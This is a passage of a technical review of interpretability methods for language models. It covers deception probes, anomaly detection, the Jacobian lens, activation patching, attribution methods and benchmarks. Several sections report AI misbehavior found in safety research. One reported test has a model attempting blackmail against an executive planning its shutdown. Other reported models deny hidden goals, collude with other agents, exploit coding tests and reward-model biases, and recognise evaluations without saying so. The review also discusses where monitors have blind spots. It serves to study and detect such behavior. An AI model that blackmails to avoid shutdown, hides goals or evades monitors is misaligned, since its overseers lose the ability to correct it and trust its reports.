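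The search needs labelled examples of the deception it is meant to detect, so it shows what a good choice of PCs could achieve but isn't a practical monitor. The "descriptions" in the table don't need those examples. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each PC, described the contrast and judged how well it would carry over to other settings.

These results count against ranking by variance, but they don't show that deception lies along the lowest-variance directions. The search covered only the 100 highest-variance PCs of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Yoo and Skapars also didn't test whether the chosen PCs affect the model's output.

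### What larger probes add

More complex probes don't solve the transfer problem on their own. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained six types of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four datasets with other kinds of lies. Their average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A probe that could also use products of activations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain the relevant information. In a separate test on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features worked about as well as the original activations.

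Much more varied training data gave better results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, some containing a false statement that the rest of the transcript contradicted. They tested their probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each action, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared a probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

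On SHADE-Arena, one of the two sets of tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. On BashArena, the other, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was clearer when the false-alarm rate was fixed at 1% of harmless steps. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

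Hollinsworth and colleagues compared linear probes with three types of more complex probe. On most of the larger models, all four types scored within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks reading one token scored 0.94, and the two types that combined information from many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

Combining tokens could help a monitor detect small signals. Suppose deception shifts an activation by 0.2 at each token, and the noise is independent across tokens with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the shift at 0.2 but reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1. However, the study didn't measure the size of the signals, so this may not be why the larger probes did better.

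The same probes can detect some lies that no reader of the transcript could identify. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be false from one model and true from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

But a simpler measure did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the most complex probe. The output probabilities therefore contained information about whether the model had lied, even when its written answer did not reveal it.

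One of the eight models pursued its goal only when the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the model's false denials almost perfectly in that setting, but flagged only 2% of its denials when the prompt described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal with free users. If so, the signal was absent rather than weak, and a more sensitive monitor would not have found it.

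### Distance from ordinary activations

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the unsafe behavior. Researchers record activations on ordinary inputs and flag any new activation that lies far from them. The usual distance adds up squared deviations, so the loudest directions dominate it. The Mahalanobis distance first divides each squared deviation by the variance along its direction:

Δ² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

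where yᵢ is the deviation from the mean along principal component i and λᵢ is the variance along it.

Suppose ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another:

| | Deviation, loud direction | Deviation, quiet direction | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | 10 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Unusual input | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 10.0 |

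The unusual input is closer to the mean than the typical one in ordinary distance. Its deviation of 1 along the low-variance direction is ten standard deviations, but it stands out only after dividing by the standard deviation.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the directions in which an image classifier's activations varied little were the most useful for detecting unusual inputs. The classifier had learned to sort photographs into ten classes, and the unusual inputs were pictures of house numbers. Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.893 for ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 0.881 with only the first 9 principal components, which held about 70% of the variance, but was 0.941 with only the other 503.

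The quiet components were nearly useless for the network's normal task. A classifier trained on the first 9 components was right 94.1% of the time, as accurate as one trained on all 512, but a classifier trained on the other 503 was right only 20.5% of the time. A monitor that dropped those 503 components, as a compression method might, would lose its best evidence that an input was unusual.

Like whitening, dividing by variance amplifies irrelevant directions. If the 4,096 components are independent and normally distributed, Δ² averages 4,096 on ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. A five-standard-deviation change in one component adds only 25, so ordinary variation hides it. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) describes the same masking effect in simulated data.

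The evidence from language models is mixed. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much activations change from one layer to the next and divides each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation. According to the paper, the most informative anomalies are in low-variance coordinates, which change little on ordinary inputs but shift sharply on inputs that induce misbehavior. *TrajGuard* (2026), a monitor for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, instead projects activations onto leading principal components before calculating Mahalanobis distances. The projection reduces noise but discards any signal outside those components before the distance calculation can amplify it.

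*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested models with hidden triggers, including one that misbehaved only if a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. In some of these tests, Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing, while an attribution-based method was almost perfect. A model can also be trained so that its activations with and without a trigger are hard to tell apart, and rescaling by variance, as Mahalanobis distance does, can't recover a difference that training has removed.

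The direction of a change may also be more informative than its size. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares activations between models to look for hidden triggers. Across eight models with implanted triggers, cosine distance generally separated the triggering prompts more sharply than the raw size of the difference.

### The Jacobian lens in alignment audits

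The Jacobian lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model may say. Gurnee and colleagues used it in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words related to tests and fiction. Claude called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognizing the test therefore seems to have been one reason Claude behaved well, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs. The comparison was with the unaltered model, so some of the change may come from the general disruption of removing any directions.

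They also examined two models trained to misbehave. The first had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests instead of solving the tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens returned words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response, but almost never did so for a comparison model. These words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents about such exploits, before it was rewarded for using the exploits. The words may therefore partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was about to do.

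The second model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions such as 17 times 23, but returned neither word for a comparison model. The logit lens, which doesn't account for the effects of later layers, found neither word in the second model.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the lens to groups of four AI agents, two of which sometimes had secret instructions to collude. Before the agents replied, the lens's top results included words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also for 33 of 100 agents with honest instructions. They also built a score that uses no labels to detect concepts shared by only two agents. Its average AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.993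 for supervised probes. In scenarios where agents had different roles and the monitor observed each only once, the score's AUROC fell to 0.519 and the probes' to 0.729.

Gurnee and colleagues directly compared the lens with SAE features in one experiment. They gave an automated auditor one tool at a time and asked it to judge 18 claims about Claude Opus 4.6's internal processing. The auditor did modestly better with the lens than with SAE features on four claims and worse on one. A third tool, which translates activations into sentences, did much better than the lens on two of the six transcripts, but its earlier findings had supplied the correct answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the role of activation size, because the tools also differ in how they describe activations. It also didn't include the two models trained to misbehave.

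A feature's strongest activations can also suggest the wrong label. The lens linked one SAE feature to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", although the feature was most active on technical and scientific text. It was active enough to find, but someone labelling it from its strongest activations might have thought it represented technical writing. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which Claude called the blackmail scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10.

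### Missed signals and possible blind spots

To show that a monitor missed a signal, researchers need to know that the signal was present. This is difficult for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

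In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign therefore provides a known label for when the model recognized an evaluation. The label is imperfect, since the model responded mainly to prompts that looked like test questions. However, telling the model it was not being evaluated reduced the sign to less than 1% of answers on every dataset.

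The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The best median AUROCs over four datasets were 0.661 for linear probes, 0.717 for the Jacobian lens and 0.632 for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of many versions of the method. Gurnee and colleagues had reported 0.853 for a lens-based score of evaluation awareness, but their labels came from another interpretability tool. A version of that score had a median of 0.531 in this study.

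One direction in this study had a large effect but was useless for detection. Pushing activations along it towards "evaluation" raised the frequency of the sign on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.9%. But without any pushing, the activations' component along that direction, measured just before the model began reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.477 on the same dataset, where 0.5 is chance. The pushes were 10–12% of the activation's norm at each of six layers and may have been much larger than the natural variation.

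The tools did miss these signals. The logit lens also failed to find "reward" and "bias", and high-variance principal components failed to transfer between deception datasets. But these failures don't show that any tool missed a signal because it was small. Donnelly and colleagues didn't measure how much variance the recognition signal had, and the logit lens also fails when later layers change how a model represents a concept.

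Monitoring tools have other blind spots because of how they work, but nobody has shown that these hide anything dangerous. The Jacobian lens can miss a direction whose effects cancel when averaged over contexts. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a similar concern about the probes for 171 emotions that Anthropic used to study misbehavior in Claude Mythos Preview. An activation component perpendicular to all 171 probe directions doesn't change the probes' readings, however large it is.

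Anthropic reported SAE features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in episodes where the model hid what it had done, but it didn't report the emotion probes' results for those episodes. Peiris proposes running the probes on the same transcripts. If their readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, that would confirm the possible blind spot, though the probes would have missed a strong signal rather than a weak one.

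## Other measures of importance and how they fail

To check whether a monitor has missed something the model uses, researchers need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on activation size. They can change part of an activation and run the rest of the network, or estimate the result from gradients. These measures are closer to causal effect than size is, but each can be wrong, and the more accurate ones tend to take more compute.

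### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every component and text, so testing 1,000 components on 100 texts takes 100,000 runs. The result also depends on the replacement value. In ordinary use, the component may never equal zero or its own average. Suppose a component is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the output is its square. The output is always 1, but replacing the component with its average, 0, changes the output to 0, so the component looks vital. Resample ablation, which uses the component's value on another input, leaves the output at 1.

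Resampling can still create combinations that the network never produces. Suppose the output is the product of two components that are always both 1 or both −1. Resampling one of them can change the output from 1 to −1, although the output is 1 on every real input. *IBCircuit* (2026) lists implausible activations among the main limits of such methods, along with treating components as independent.

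Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components that are normally inactive can take over when an earlier one is ablated, which is called self-repair. For example, suppose component A writes 1, a later component B writes 1 minus whatever A wrote, and the output is their sum. Normally B writes 0. If we set A to zero, B writes 1 and the output stays the same. If we also hold B at its normal value of 0, the output falls to 0. So the model can do without A, even though A normally supplies the whole output.

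### Activation patching

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. To find where a model recalls a landmark's location, researchers might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activation, and insert that activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes to "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer.

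Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the second input largely determines what the experiment tests. They use the example of indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second input contains a random name, patching shows how the model chooses the right name over a random one, which is not the same as how it produces the right name.

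Patching one component at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ runs for n components, or more than a million for 20. Even so, researchers usually treat the results of single-component patching as correct when they test methods that need less compute.

### Gradients and saturation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without performing it. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output:

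estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient.

One backward pass computes the gradients for every component. If the activation is replaced with zero, the estimated effect is minus the gradient times the activation, which is an older measure of importance.

Gradient times activation fails as an estimate when the output has saturated, meaning that it barely responds to small changes. Suppose a component has the value a = 6 and the output is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 as a increases. The output is 0.998 and the gradient is only 0.0025, so gradient times activation is 0.015. Setting the component to zero lowers the output to 0.5, a change of 0.498, which is about 34 times the estimate.

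Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one. The gradient is 0.25 at 0 and falls towards zero as a increases. Its average at the midpoints of five equal steps is 0.083, and multiplying that by 6 gives 0.498, which is correct to three decimal places.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate using curvature, as Optimal Brain Damage does for weights. If the activation changes by δ, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the activation. In the logistic example, adding this term raises the estimate only to 0.059, because the change is too large for one correction. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.488. Zhang and Wang also treat an estimate as suspect if the ratio of the correction to the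 original estimate is above 0.3. In this example the ratio is about 3.

They compared the methods with exact patching in several language models. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients used ten steps, which required as many backward passes as five corrected steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Five corrected steps |
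|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | Not run | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | Not run | 48.7% |

The better methods nearly remove the error on some tasks but leave most of it on factual recall. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama because integrating separately for each attention head would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%.

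These errors can change which components researchers select. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A correction moved it up to 12th. The errors usually arise in later layers rather than in the component itself. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response, and using the activation function's curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%.

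Integrated gradients can hide the effect of a small change. If the output rises by 1 over the first half of the path and falls by 1 over the second, the average gradient is zero, which is correct for the full replacement but not for a smaller change. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more general limit. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods like integrated gradients, whose scores sum to the total change and add up across models, can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes.

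### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods by the circuits they find. A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that is meant to explain how a model performs a task. Each method ranks the connections. Mueller and colleagues then keep the top-ranked ones, replace everything else with its value on a second input, and measure the logit difference m between the right answer and the second input's answer. A circuit's faithfulness is

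f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept))/(m(full model) − m(nothing kept)).

The score f is 1 if the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages |1 − f| over circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column gives the AUROC for how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the others in a small model whose circuit is known.

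| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average value | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, second input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
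| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. It moves the whole input along the path, so five passes cover every component. Its advantage over plain attribution patching was large for Qwen on IOI but small or absent elsewhere.

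Exact patching worked best for GPT-2 but poorly for Qwen, and it was worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and measuring each connection alone may not predict the effect of changing many together.

The results also depended on what value replaced each activation. Rankings that used values from a second input usually had lower CMDs than rankings that used averages, and a constant trained to do as little damage as possible worked about as well as the average. But the CMD test also replaces activations with values from a second input, which favors rankings made the same way. On the known circuit, plain attribution patching did slightly better with averages.

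None of these methods ranks connections by activation size or variance. The closest is information flow routes, which keeps a connection if the vector one component writes is similar to the vector another reads, and does not measure causal effects. It usually did better than chance but much worse than the causal methods. This is only weak evidence about size, because similarity and size are different properties.

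A second part of MIB tests whether methods can find a given variable inside an activation. One baseline uses principal components but trains a mask to select them by their effect rather than their variance. On easier science questions, the variable was the position of the right answer. Swapping the selected components gave the expected output in 64% of cases in Gemma-2-2B and 72% in Llama-3.1-8B. The same procedure scored 63% and 69% with ordinary coordinates and 54% and 55% with SAE features, while DAS scored 76% and 74%. PCA therefore provides usable directions if they are selected by something other than variance.

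### Better scores and better explanations

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's follow-up competition, in which combining several methods improved some results. One team averaged the scores of four methods. Another recalculated each connection's score on different data samples and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. The second team's method matched or slightly improved the best previous CMD on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

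Arora and colleagues made a much larger gain with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which learns a ranking of components directly. At each training step, it keeps a random number of components and partly replaces the others with their values on a second input. It then adjusts the ranking by gradient descent to preserve the model's original answer. Because the number of components kept changes at every step, one ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes.

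MAttr averaged 5.6 on MIB's public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next method. The leaderboard uses the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which averages f itself rather than its distance from 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. This shows that MAttr is very good at finding components that promote the right answer, but not that its circuits reproduce the model's normal behavior almost three times as well as the next method's.

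Arora and colleagues point out another flaw in CPR. Half of the score comes from circuits that keep more than half the model, and even a random ranking earns about 0.25 there. They therefore also measured how often a circuit's output favored the right answer, giving small circuits more weight. On that measure, MAttr beat integrated gradients for some types of component and scored slightly lower for others. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which looks for components that matter in combination, found that MAttr's circuits scored slightly higher than its own on MIB's faithfulness measure.

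However, a circuit with high faithfulness may not be the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four methods 30 times on each of fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. The worse of two circuits sometimes had higher faithfulness, even when both came from the same method and were the same size. Researchers who select circuits by faithfulness alone could therefore reject a better explanation they had already found.

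None of the rankings in the competition or in the MAttr comparison used activation size alone either. The benchmark shows that causal methods beat random rankings by a wide margin, but it doesn't show how much they would improve on ranking by size.

### Sensitivity in a particular context

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026), Or Shafran and Mor Geva measured how sensitive the output is to each direction in the residual stream. They used the matrix G to predict the KL divergence that a push along a direction would cause. The predictions closely followed the measured divergences for 64 random directions and 14 strengths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

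Sensitivity was highly concentrated. Shafran and Geva calculated the participation ratio of G's eigenvalues, which gives the effective number of directions that share the sensitivity. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or 0.7–1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. The ratio was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones.

The other directions can still have an effect. Suppose 23 of 4,000 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest have 0.001. The participation ratio is about 32, but the 3,977 weak directions account for 15% of the total sensitivity. G also leaves out how far activations normally move.

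High sensitivity is also not enough to promote a particular concept. For a small push, the change in the probability of words that express the concept is the product of three factors:

- **Capacity** is the sensitivity of the output to the push.
- **Responsiveness** depends on the probability that the concept's words already have. It is low if they are very unlikely or almost certain.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the concept's words and the logit changes that the push causes.

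Shafran and Geva pushed activations towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text and compared the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the push could suppress the concept. We would expect these results for small pushes because the formula multiplies the three factors. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the formula remains useful for the larger pushes used in steering.

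How readily the model responds limits steering, even when the direction is good. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. This held for both concept directions and random ones.

Alignment can outweigh capacity. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the "green" direction's alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of answering "green" as pushing at the last position.

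The best direction for a concept also changed from one text to another. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two texts were almost perpendicular. Even in later layers, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When a direction taken from one text was tested on another, it reached less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

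To use this for steering, Shafran and Geva averaged G over texts for each concept and trained a probe restricted to the 128 most sensitive directions. Compared with ordinary probes, the restricted probes raised a combined score for concept expression and fluency by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering with the restricted probes often worked only about as well as steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, so much of the gain comes from correcting a weakness of ordinary probes.

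### Why average sensitivity can look uniform

Averaging over many texts can hide this concentration. Suppose a network has two directions, and its output is sensitive only to the first in half of all texts and only to the second in the rest. The average sensitivity is the same for both, although only one matters in any given text.

The same can happen in a larger space. Suppose each text makes the output equally sensitive to 25 perpendicular directions, chosen at random from a space of 4,000 dimensions. After averaging G over N texts, the effective number of directions is about

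1/(1/(25N) + (1 − 1/N)/4,000).

| Texts averaged | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 237 |
| 100 | 1,544 |
| 1,000 | 3,451 |

With 1,000 texts, sensitivity looks spread over most of the space. Unlike in the Jacobian lens, nothing cancels here, because G contains squared responses.

The restricted probes improved steering even though they relied on an average of G, so some sensitive directions recur across texts. But a nearly uniform average doesn't show that all directions matter equally in each text. To test that, researchers need to measure how concentrated the sensitivity is in each text before averaging.

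### An effect through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how a direction learned by its causal effect, as in DAS, can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, even though this method seems to avoid the weaknesses of both activation size and probes.

In their simplest example, a network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs the third coordinate plus twice the second, which equals x. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

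Now suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying the component from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as we would expect if this direction carried the input to the output. But the network normally uses the third coordinate, which the patch leaves at 1. The patch changes the output because the disconnected first coordinate differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction transfers part of that difference to the dormant second coordinate, which affects the output.

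Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a similar case in GPT-2. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, patching along a direction learned inside one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers, because a layer's output matrix maps many directions in its hidden activations to zero. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem, and confirmed one there with further experiments.

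### The reply and the state of the dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the proposed test for illusions also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore and checks whether patching the rest has the same effect. In the toy network, patching the third coordinate, which carries the input, gives an output of 5. After the ignored part is removed, the output is only 1.8, so the test wrongly labels this coordinate an illusion.

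That calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing part of the direction leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the mismatch worse. But the rescaled patch gives 5, and it also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because both directions leave the same vector after rescaling. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the two directions, and the toy network doesn't settle whether the test works.

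Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the learned directions in feed-forward layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of the answers right. They think this shows that the search failed to find the variable, rather than that it found a convincing illusion. They agree that the geometry is common, but see it as a fact about how networks represent information that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

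In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed a more general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?* They compared patching along learned directions with patching the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole changes the output by 1 and one part changes it by 3, the other parts together must change it by −2. The part along a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without being a better representation of the variable.

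If training keeps rewarding a larger effect, a learned direction can end up with a larger effect than the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) in the final activation changed the preference between two answers three times as much as replacing the whole activation did. Training the direction to match the whole activation's effect, rather than to have the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. DAS directions also had a clear effect in the intended direction in 4,300 of the 4,630 places where patching the whole activation did not.

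Researchers can thus test whether a learned effect is larger than the one the network produces. But this comparison can't settle the original dispute. In the toy network, patching the whole activation also gives 5, so researchers can't detect the dormant pathway from the size of the effect. The comparison would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues confirmed in GPT-2, because its effect was 140.7% on the same scale, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests detectors more directly, using interventions for which the researchers know whether the mechanism is right.

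### Decomposing weights by what they compute

All these measures start with existing components or search for directions in activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts that each perform a separate computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of terms that each respond to one input direction and produce output along another.

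For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of a matrix whose entries are all 1.5 and a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the second term outputs zero, so we can remove it without changing the output. No entry of the original matrix is zero, so neither checking the size of each weight nor deleting weights one at a time would reveal that this term is unnecessary for this input. Singular value decomposition would find the same two terms here, but it requires its terms to be perpendicular, while parameter decomposition does not.

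The method trains a second function to predict how important each term is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It shrinks the terms by random amounts, which can be larger for less important terms, and penalizes both changes in the output and high importance scores. A large term can therefore have an importance of zero on inputs where shrinking it doesn't change the output.

This method requires new training for each network, and the result can depend on how strongly that training penalizes importance. The original experiments used small networks with known mechanisms, so the answers could be checked, but they don't show how well the method works on large language models. A term that is unnecessary on the training inputs may still matter on unusual ones.

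### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the purpose:

| Question | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What can we delete? | Estimated damage, such as weight size times input norm, or a curvature-based estimate | Delete the selected parts together, then test every behavior that has to survive |
| What does the model use here? | Attribution patching or integrated gradients to narrow the search, then activation patching | Look for self-repair, try several replacement values, and compare learned directions with the whole activation |
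| What could steer the model? | Sensitivity in the current context, together with alignment with the intended change | Use pushes of realistic size, and measure fluency and side effects |
| What should we watch? | A probe trained on varied examples, or a distance that accounts for variance | Test new situations and the false-alarm rate, and intervene before claiming that the model uses the signal |
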